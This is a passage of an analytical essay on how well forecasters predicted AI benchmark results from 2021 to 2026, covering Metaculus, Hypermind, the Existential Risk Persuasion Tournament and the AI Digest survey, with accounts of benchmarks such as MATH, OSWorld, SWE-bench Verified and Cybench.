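This gap can bias the record in a similar way to censoring, although with censoring the answer doesn't exist yet. A company that reaches a milestone usually announces it, and a moderator can then resolve the question as "yes" in minutes. To resolve it as "no", the moderator must establish that nobody anywhere reached the milestone. Metaculus acknowledges that some questions have no clear way to resolve as "no", so they realistically end in either "yes" or cancellation. If successes are recorded more reliably than failures, forecasters will look more pessimistic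 about AI than they were.

According to Lehmann, Metaculus corrects its public track record for events that happened before their deadlines, which deals with censoring but doesn't fill in answers that nobody entered. Lehmann also describes an incentive that could distort the forecasts. Forecasters who want points soon have a reason to put extra probability on early dates, because they gain points quickly if the event happens early, while the penalty if it happens late is years away.

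### After 2023

Metaculus's later scores across all topics look much better than its record on AI questions. *The Oracle’s Fingerprint* (2026) reports a community Brier score of 0.084 on 568 questions. The mix of questions is different, so this doesn't show that forecasts about AI have improved.

Forecasts of computing power, at least, seem to have gone from too high to too low. The tournament's forecasters expected the largest AI training run by early 2023 to use almost twice as much computation as it did. In a separate Metaculus project, published in February 2023, the public forecast for the largest run by 2025 was about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The largest known run by then, for xAI's model Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10²⁶, nearly eight times as many.

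*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median Metaculus forecast for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) was 50 years away in 2020 and under ten years away by 2025. Metaculus's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions do, but the predicted date still moved about 35 years earlier in five years, a far larger change than any timing error in the tournament.

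Published track records can change later forecasts. After Prieto's analysis appeared, Metaculus opened a question on whether its community would keep underestimating progress on benchmarks, and warned that forecasters might now overcorrect. Prieto also thought forecasters had probably begun to expect faster progress.

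## Forecasts of exam-style benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad, 2021 to 2025

Most benchmark forecasts in the Metaculus tournament were off by a few points. Forecasters missed one score by almost 38 points in another contest from the same period, which used harder tests of knowledge and reasoning. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned that contest in August 2021 from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. He asked forecasters to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

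The best known of the four benchmarks are MATH, a set of competition maths problems that the system must answer without being given options, and MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. Of the other two, one tests whether a system can recognise actions in short videos, and the other tests whether it can classify pictures subtly altered to fool it.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error in points | Inside the 90% interval? |
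|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 too low | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 too low | No |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 too low | Yes |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 too high | Yes |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to rise to 21% by June 2023, 31% by June 2024 and 52% by June 2025. The score reached their 2025 level almost three years early. In 2021, Steinhardt had been surprised that the forecasters expected such fast progress.

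The size of the MATH error depended on the day Google published its results for Minerva, a model with extra training on mathematical text. Minerva's score of 50.3% happened to come out on the day that settled the forecasts, and until then the record was about 7%. If the paper had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about six points too high, and forecasters would have appeared slightly too optimistic about AI in mathematics. The error in timing would have changed by at most a day.

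The small prizes, about $20 per person for each question, and the limits that Hypermind's website put on the width of some forecasts probably don't fully explain the forecasters' errors. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a separate forecast of the MATH score in 2026. Its members faced no limit on width, and they put about 75% of their probability below the score that Minerva reached in 2022. Eli Lifland, who published his own forecasts for the contest, thought a better interface might have brought the MMLU result inside his range but very probably not the MATH result.

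### The forecasts for 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores in June 2023. He based them on an hour's discussion with his research group, as he explained in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. The best MATH score turned out to be 69.6%, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, by GPT-4. Both were near the middle of his forecasts, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd gave similar forecasts on the same day and did slightly better.

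Hypermind's forecasters predicted the MATH result well this time, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Their July median for MMLU was 72.5%. Steinhardt said at the time that this looked too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%. The forecasters had another month to revise their answers after he published this.

Forecasts for MATH improved mostly because the later ones were made closer to the target date. The 2021 forecast for June 2023 was 21%, almost 49 points too low. Forecasters in July 2022 already knew about Minerva and had to predict a rise of 19 points in one year, whereas the 2021 forecasters had to predict a tenfold rise in two years. Two questions are also too few to show that Steinhardt or Metaculus had become well calibrated.

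Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind his forecast. He had expected gains on MATH from better step-by-step reasoning and further training on mathematics. He later attributed about 11 points of the gain to GPT-4 being larger and better trained than Minerva, and about eight to training GPT-4 on worked solutions. He had overlooked that larger models are usually also trained on more data.

A dispute over whether models could use calculators made the next round harder to judge. In August 2023 a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code. A member of the team behind the benchmark objected that the problems are meant to be solved without a calculator, since a short script can solve some of them by trying every possible answer. The Metaculus question contained no such rule, although a comment below a related question did. The two readings of the question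 gave scores almost 15 points apart, a larger gap than Hypermind's error on MMLU that year.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a much larger exercise, ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters, chosen for their very accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, and 80 experts in fields including AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology. They answered questions about threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds, with rewards for both accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

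Both groups underestimated AI progress, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament. The summary gives the probability each group had assigned to the progress that occurred. QuALITY, the third benchmark, tests understanding of long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
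| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

For the three benchmarks, these figures presumably mean the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one. The experts averaged 30% and the superforecasters 12%, while well-calibrated forecasts would be expected to average 50%. The experts therefore placed 70% of their probability below the actual scores and the superforecasters 88%, compared with 63% for the benchmark questions in the Metaculus tournament.

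With only three results, luck could explain the experts' figure. If the results were independent, calibrated forecasters would average 30% or less about one time in eight. They would average 12% or less fewer than one time in a hundred, so luck is a less likely explanation for the superforecasters' figure. However, the results are not really independent, since one strong language model could beat expectations on all three tests.

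The superforecasters were slow to account for Minerva's result. In the tournament's first stage, they gave a 95% probability that the 2024 MATH score would be below 55%, although Minerva reached 50.3% at about that time. They raised their forecasts in the second stage, when at least one participant cited the Hypermind result as a warning against underestimating progress, but their final forecasts were still too low. The experts may have done better at first because more of them had heard of Minerva.

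Later comparisons found a similar pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel of experts has also underestimated benchmark progress, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

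### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual competition for high-school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six, just enough for a gold medal. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the Olympiad's president confirming that Google DeepMind scored 35 out of 42.

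The experts' median forecast for this milestone was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The milestone came about five years earlier than the experts predicted and ten years earlier than the superforecasters did. It came two years and nine months after the tournament ended in October 2022, while the experts had expected a wait nearly three times as long and the superforecasters one more than four times as long.

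Censoring affects this case, since the question could be resolved by mid-2025 only because AI won gold so early. But the low probabilities are still informative. Events given a 2.3% probability should happen about once in 43 cases, and those given the experts' 8.6% about once in 12.

In early 2022, the AI researcher Paul Christiano recorded his and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's predictions for the Olympiads up to 2025 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of meeting the challenge, about seven times the superforecasters' later figure for gold. Christiano gave a 4% chance to a narrower event, that AI would solve the competition's hardest problem by then. That did not happen, since neither company's model solved the sixth problem in 2025.

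The gold medal was also partly luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. An exam with one more problem of intermediate difficulty would have been a better test, and the models might have missed gold. The competition is held once a year, so a narrow miss would have delayed the milestone by a year. The delay would probably not have been longer, because *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems had perfect scores of 42 at the July 2026 Olympiad. Even with that delay, the experts' forecast would have been about four years too late and the superforecasters' about nine.

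Metaculus also asked when AI would win Olympiad gold, but only for open-source systems. After the Minerva result in 2022, forecasters' expected wait fell from about ten years to about seven, or 2029. A later version of Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) has a median of April 2026, with a quarter of the probability before February 2025 and a quarter after March 2028. The 2025 medals did not settle this question because neither company's model was open-source. Ignoring the open-source requirement, the 2022 forecast was about four years too late, which was closer than either tournament group's forecast.

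### Why the median did not beat a trend line

Pooling the tournament participants' forecasts by taking their median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation of the individual participants' scores. If those scores followed a bell curve, the median forecast would be more accurate than about 84% of the individuals. Well-educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile.

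Yet across all 38 questions, the median forecast did not beat trend extrapolation, and the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that it beat an assumption of no change. Individual participants did worse than both simple methods, so the median could be much more accurate than they were without beating trend extrapolation.

The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, such as those about weapons, or quantities that change slowly. On such questions the simple methods are very hard to beat, and a forecaster who expects a change usually loses by it. Participants expected green technology, for example, to improve much faster than it did:

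| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

An average over all 38 questions therefore cannot show whether the crowd or the trend line was more accurate on AI. Suppose, as an invented example, that four of the questions concerned AI and the other 34 concerned slow-moving subjects. On the slow-moving subjects, the trend line misses by 1 unit on average and the crowd by 1.2. On AI, the trend line misses by 3 and the crowd by 2. The crowd is more accurate on AI, but its average miss over all 38 questions is 1.28, against 1.21 for the trend line. In the real results, the trend line could equally have been more accurate on AI.

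The right trend to extrapolate on a benchmark like MATH is not obvious. Before Minerva, the trend was almost flat at 7%, and extending it would have given forecasts that were far too low. Once Minerva's result was out, a straight line from the August 2021 score to the June 2022 score would have reached 100% by the middle of 2023, when the best score was 69.6%.

The same averaging affects the comparison between the two groups. Superforecasters and experts had almost identical accuracy overall, but the experts did better on AI and worse on hydrogen and carbon capture. The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did on all three topics, which helped their accuracy on AI, where change was fast, but hurt it on the other two, where change was slow. Their lead on AI is therefore only limited evidence that they understood AI better, since some of it may reflect a general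 tendency of specialists to expect fast progress in their own field.

### A virology test and a laboratory trial

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Participants predicted when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to solve problems in virology experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030.

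The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had matched a group of top-performing virologists by April 2025. This was months after the survey and about five years or more before most participants expected it. The median expert had put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched such a group.

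The error may reflect participants' limited knowledge of existing models more than poor foresight. A biologist who did not know how well models already performed on such problems could have been nearly as wrong about the present as about the future. Respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey had a similar difficulty when they gave future dates for milestones that AI had already reached. Censoring also affects the result, since the institute reported only one of the survey's 13 capability scenarios as met and another, on long written answers about biological threats, as probably met.

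A later study found a large error in the opposite direction. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and mid-2025 language models. Before the results were known, 77 forecasters predicted how many novices would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe these forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

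| Forecast or result | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only four or five people succeeded in each half of the trial, too few to rule out a small benefit from the models. The percentages are far below the 27% that forecasters expected, which would have meant about 20 successes. The forecasters overestimated novices in general, and they also expected AI to help much more than it did.

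This result fits the suggestion Prieto raised about the Metaculus tournament, that AI can advance quickly on tests while its practical effects lag behind. A model can answer questions about experiments without enabling a beginner to carry them out. As in 2022, the superforecasters expected less from AI than the experts did, and this time their forecasts were the closest. However, the result comes from a single trial, and Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. After learning the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with access to language models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

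## The AI Digest survey of forecasts for the end of 2025

Both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated how high AI benchmark scores would be about two years later. A survey by the website AI Digest set an easier task, because it asked about scores only one year ahead. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people took part. They predicted the best score on each of five benchmarks by 31 December 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). They also answered questions about OpenAI's ratings of its own models' risks, AI companies' revenue and public concern about AI.

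AI Digest found most respondents through its newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a random sample of any profession. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but that most of these had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a similar milestone an even chance of arriving by 2047. Three-quarters of the AI Digest respondents saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If these views had distorted their forecasts, their predicted scores should have been too high.

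The organisers limited which elicitation methods counted. On SWE-bench Verified, they accepted only pass@1, success on a single attempt, because a working engineer can't check a solution against the hidden tests used to grade it. They therefore excluded the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3, which they described as the best of five attempts. On RE-Bench, they allowed many attempts if the total cost was lower than paying human experts. The best score at the time, about 0.6, came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made 128 half-hour attempts at each task for about $1,300.

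### Results on four benchmarks

The survey's aggregate was the median of the respondents' own median forecasts.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |

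The median forecast for the fifth benchmark, Cybench, was 20 points too low. For the four benchmarks in the table, the median forecast was far more accurate than a forecast of no change, which would have missed by 26 to 48 points on the three scored in percentages. Forecasters overestimated the rise on SWE-bench Verified by about a quarter and underestimated the rise on OSWorld by about a quarter. Trend extrapolation would have been a harder baseline to beat, but FrontierMath had almost no trend to extrapolate because it was less than two months old when OpenAI announced o3.

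The RE-Bench forecast was probably less precise than it looks. The question asked for the average over seven tasks, but the outcome of 1.13 is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them. If it had averaged less than about 1.03 on the other two, its full score would have been below the forecast. But nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, two strong rivals, and either might have scored higher. Some respondents also overlooked the benchmark's ceiling and forecast more than 1.82, which Epoch AI estimates is the highest possible average.

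### How early or late the forecast levels arrived

A system called CoAct-1 passed the OSWorld forecast about five months before the end of the year. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark, listed its score as 60.76% in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, published on 28 July 2025.

CoAct-1's design helps explain why many forecasts were too low. *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model divides each job between an agent that clicks and types on the screen and an agent that writes and runs code. Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld's tasks and found that about 15% needed only a text terminal and that scripts could replace much of the clicking in another 30%. Coding ability, which was improving quickly, therefore helped more than respondents with low forecasts expected. They tended to think that OSWorld needed visual skills that language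 models lacked.

The forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 was about three months too early. The first higher score seems to be the 93.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview in its *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April. Even if another system passed 88% slightly earlier, the forecast was at least seven weeks too early, because the record was still 80.9% on 23 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

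Dividing the 7.1-point miss by the monthly gain would have given a worse estimate of the wait. The record had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, or one point a month, which implies a wait of about seven months, but a single model release then added 13 points.

It is less clear how much the benchmark still measured by then. OpenAI's engineers checked 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the task description didn't mention. The flawed tasks come to about 82, or 16% of the benchmark, so a system that failed all of them could score at most about 84%, below the forecast. To score 93.9% on all 500 tasks, a system would have to pass more than 50 of the 82.

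OpenAI suspects that models pass such tasks partly because they saw the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and when prompted it could reproduce the exact original fix for at least one task. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lower share of faulty tasks, 5 to 10%, and found that 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one of the models it had run. The recorded scores show that the forecast was too early, but they may measure software engineering skill less well than they did in 2024.

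On RE-Bench and FrontierMath, the best scores at the end of 2025 were just above the median forecasts. Systems probably passed the forecast levels late in the year, so the forecasts' timing errors were probably small.

### How o3 changed the forecasts

About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2%. The AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, ranks 413 respondents in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Of these, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it.

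The earlier group's median forecast for FrontierMath was roughly 11%, about 30 points below the eventual result, and the later group's was roughly 51%, about 10 points above it. By the end of 2024, o3 had already passed the earlier group's forecast for the end of 2025. The overall median of 40% was off by only 0.7 points, but only because it fell between two groups that had missed in opposite directions. If the survey had opened a month later, the error would probably have been about 10 points.

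A small group on Metaculus answered the same questions in early 2025, when everyone knew about o3. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows these forecasts, each from 10 to 15 people:

| Benchmark | AI Digest median | Metaculus forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 89.3% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 65.7% | 40.7% |

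The Metaculus group expected more progress on all four benchmarks. This made its forecast much better on OSWorld, slightly worse on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, and 25 points too high on FrontierMath. An Epoch AI analyst also overestimated progress on FrontierMath, expecting in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by December. He later concluded that he had given too much weight to o3's sudden jump.

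In the earlier Metaculus tournament, forecasters lowered their expectations when months passed without a new record. After o3, they raised their expectations too far. Both errors could come from treating the last few months as a guide to the next year.

Answering after the announcement still seems to have helped a little. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project ranked 8th among the early respondents but 41st overall, so 33 of the top 41 (80%) answered after the announcement, compared with 67% of all ranked respondents.

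### Coverage of the 80% intervals

Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast, but fewer than two in five of those who answered a benchmark question gave a valid interval.

| Benchmark | Valid intervals | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |

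Together, 557 of the 684 intervals contained the outcome, or 81%. This looks like excellent calibration, but the 684 intervals cover only five outcomes, and those for the same outcome tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent observations a correlated sample is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of intervals and r is the correlation between any two of them, meaning how strongly one person's success predicts another's. The real value of r is unknown, but if it were 0.3, the 132 FrontierMath intervals would provide only about as much information as three independent ones, and adding a thousand more respondents would hardly change that.

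Five outcomes are also too few to show much about any one person's calibration. If the questions were independent, a forecaster whose intervals contain the truth 80% of the time would get at least four of the five right about 74% of the time. An overconfident forecaster, whose intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time, would still do that well about 34% of the time. Benchmark scores tend to rise together when a strong model comes out, which makes the two forecasters even harder to tell apart.

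The 85.8% for OSWorld may also be the share of intervals that contained an outdated outcome. Epoch AI's main results give the outcome as 72.6%, but the appendix that reports coverage still discusses an earlier figure of 66.3%.

### Why short and long timelines scored alike

Respondents who expected machines to outperform human workers by 2030 did no better on the benchmark questions than those who expected this later. Their mean score was −0.014, compared with 0.059 for the other group. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would appear about 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

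People with short timelines tended to forecast higher scores. Higher forecasts were more accurate on OSWorld and Cybench but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, so the gains and losses may have largely cancelled out. With other benchmarks, people with either short or long timelines might have been more accurate overall.

Timelines also depend on how people interpret benchmarks. Two people can expect the same score on a coding test and still disagree about whether such a system is close to replacing programmers. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Lifland expected human-level AI in about 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is decades away. One of their main disagreements is over how much can be learned from benchmarks about progress towards it.

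Accuracy on the survey's benchmark questions is not evidence that human-level AI will arrive in 2030 rather than 2040, because respondents who expected it later were just as accurate. This weakens an inference that the AI Futures Project draws from the survey. It notes that the median respondent was about right on benchmarks and expected human-level AI in 2030, which would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for that date.

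### Risk ratings and revenue

OpenAI rated its models' risks in four areas as low, medium, high or critical, and respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise by the end of 2025.

| Risk area | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
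| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Not scored |

The first two ratings rose before OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025. The new system dropped persuasion and redefined the chemical and biological category, so in May Binksmith and colleagues planned to leave the other two questions unscored. However, the final results count the third question as "yes". The median forecast's Brier score averages 0.14 on the first two questions, well below the 0.25 for always answering 50%, but 0.26 when the third is included.

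Respondents doubted that a model could help people with basic training create a biological weapon, but Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met this condition. However, a company's rating of its model depends partly on how cautious the company decides to be. In the later laboratory trial, novices with access to mid-2025 models did no better than those without, which suggests that a model with a high rating may not provide much practical help.

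Respondents were furthest off on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (monthly revenue multiplied by 12) of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 57.7% of respondents' 80% intervals contained it.

Part of this error came from the survey. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains about 40% of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing nearly fivefold in a year, when many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

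Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made the same error and predicted $17 billion. Reviewing her forecasts in Planned Obsolescence, she first thought she had confused annualised revenue with the year's total, which did come to about $17 billion, but then realised that she had only multiplied the survey's starting figure. Her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 made its jump a week after she answered.

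Cotra points out that this is the opposite of the usual view that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate AI's practical use. The result of another question fits the usual view better, because respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

### When the outcome itself can move

XLANG Lab announced a major revision of OSWorld on the same day that CoAct-1 passed 60% on the benchmark. The lab had worked through more than 300 reported problems. Some websites had changed or begun to block automated visitors, some instructions were ambiguous, and some marking scripts rejected correct answers. XLANG Lab says that it mainly changed the marking and left the tasks unchanged where it could, but Epoch AI found that the update affected most task instructions. About 10% of the instructions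 have changed since that update, and another 10% of tasks depend on live websites.

Lifland first intended to settle the survey question using scores on the original version of OSWorld. In the comments on Manifold's prediction market for the question, *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, he wrote that he would estimate a score on that version if nobody published one. The market's users also compared scores on the two versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26–28% on the original and about 36% on the revised version, while an OpenAI agent's score fell from 36% to about 31%.

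These changes are large enough to affect the timing error. If the revision helped CoAct-1 as much as it helped Claude, CoAct-1 would have scored about 52% on the original tasks, too low to reach the forecast level in July. The step limit also matters. Song and colleagues gave CoAct-1 up to 150 steps per task, and a later comparison lists it at 59.9% with a limit of 100, just below the forecast.

That comparison comes from *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which also presents the system that achieved the final score. The survey's organisers first put the best score at 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, which doubled the error of the median forecast from 6.3 to 12.6 points. To reach the higher score, the system makes ten attempts at each task, five with GPT-5 and five with Claude Opus 4.5. One model summarises each attempt, and another chooses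 the one that looks best. A single attempt with GPT-5 averaged 62.6%, close to the median forecast of 60%.

The rules excluded pass@k, in which a system succeeds if any of its k attempts is correct, because the human testers had only one try and could not see the marking. This left open whether to count a system that made ten attempts and used a model to choose between them. One Manifold trader argued that the system differed from pass@k because its attempts shared a plan. The paper describes them as separate, complete attempts, so that argument fails. A better argument for counting the system is that the model choosing between the attempts has no access to the official marks and can choose wrongly.

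The cost rule is a more serious obstacle, although the organisers accepted the score. It required the computing to cost no more than paying a person to do the same task. The median task took the human testers about two minutes, which comes to one dollar at $30 an hour. Ten attempts need about 350 calls to a model, so each call would have to cost less than a third of a cent.

FrontierMath had a different problem, because its starting and final scores came from different evaluators. The survey gave o3's score as 24%, based on OpenAI's testing. The final score of 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose best result for o3 was 18.7%. The score therefore rose about 17 points from OpenAI's figure but 22 from Epoch AI's. If respondents had seen the lower figure and still expected a 16-point rise, their median forecast would have been about 35%, nearly six points too low.

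Even one evaluator's results can shift without any change in the models. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it uses 484 of the 500 tasks and significantly upgraded the software around the models in February 2026.

Costa audited 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions up to August 2026 to examine the problem more generally. Linking an old version of a test to a new one requires systems that have been tested on both. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change in scale would take roughly 23 to 31 such systems, but the two links he studied had only seven and six, and the comparison of OSWorld versions on Manifold had two.

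Costa also found that 52 of the audit's 71 main measurements came from a single programme run by METR, the organisation that created RE-Bench. Any flaw in that programme's tasks or marking could affect all 52. He selected the systems himself, so the proportion may differ in the wider literature.

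## Cybench forecasts and the benchmark's saturation in February 2026

The AI Digest survey's largest benchmark error was on Cybench, which is built from security competitions. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the actual score was 82%. In February 2026 an Anthropic model solved almost every task on almost every attempt, and the company called the benchmark saturated. Metaculus and Manifold users had also forecast the end-of-2025 score, so their accuracy can be compared with that of the survey's respondents. The size of each group's error depends on which tasks and how many attempts are counted.

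### Forty tasks from four competitions

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests AI systems on 40 tasks from "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams race to find a secret string of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed computer system. Seventeen tasks come from HackTheBox, 12 from SekaiCTF, nine from Glacier and two from HKCert, all held between 2022 and 2024. An AI system solves a task by submitting the correct flag and gets no partial credit, so each of the 40 tasks adds either zero or 2.5 percentage points to its score.

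Cybench grades difficulty by first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team in the competition took. The times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. HackTheBox had 4,493 teams, so a typical team would usually have needed much longer than the fastest. First solve times are only a rough guide to difficulty, since a team may spend part of that time on other problems. At least one team solved each task, but possibly no single team could have solved all 40.

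In 2024, first solve time predicted which tasks AI could do. The eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested succeeded on most attempts at tasks with a first solve time of 11 minutes or less. Without step-by-step guidance, none of them solved a task with a longer first solve time. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven tasks, or 17.5%. The hardest task in the benchmark had a first solve time 136 times that of the hardest task any model solved without guidance.

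### From 17.5% to 100% in twenty months

Most of the later scores come from Anthropic's own tests. The main independent source is CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Published | Model | Score | Tester and attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| End of 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | 35% | Starting figure in the AI Digest survey |
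| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 73.5% | CAISI |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60%, or 76.5% | Anthropic, one attempt or ten |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | Anthropic, one attempt |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | Anthropic, one attempt |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | Anthropic, one attempt |

Progress was uneven. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored only 35.9% with ten attempts per task. Seven months later, Sonnet 4.5 scored more than twice as much under the same conditions. Before then, someone who followed only Anthropic's models might have concluded that the record had stalled.

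Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that most of the model's improvement was on medium tasks, with first solve times from 21 minutes to an hour and a half, and hard tasks, which took longer. In 2024, models had solved only tasks with first solve times of up to 11 minutes.

Given 30 attempts, Opus 4.6 solved every task that Anthropic ran. Anthropic wrote that saturation "was expected" from the trajectory of earlier scores. In its system cards for the two previous models, it had predicted continued improvement, "potentially quite quickly" in one case, but gave no score or date to check against the outcome.

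### Three forecasts for the end of 2025

The median forecast among the 345 respondents to the AI Digest question was that the Cybench score would rise 27 points in a year, from 35% to 62%. It rose 47 points, to 82%. The median forecast was much more accurate than a forecast of no change, but the rise it predicted was less than three-fifths of the actual one.

A far smaller group of forecasters came closer. Metaculus's question *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* (2024) opened on 4 December 2024, and the median forecast was 70.3% with eight forecasters. The middle half of their combined distribution ran from 59.3% to 80.0%, and the outcome was just above that range. The median later reached 82.6% with nine forecasters, almost exactly the outcome, but scores published during 2025 could explain the change, so the later figure is weak evidence of how well anyone could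 have predicted the result a year ahead.

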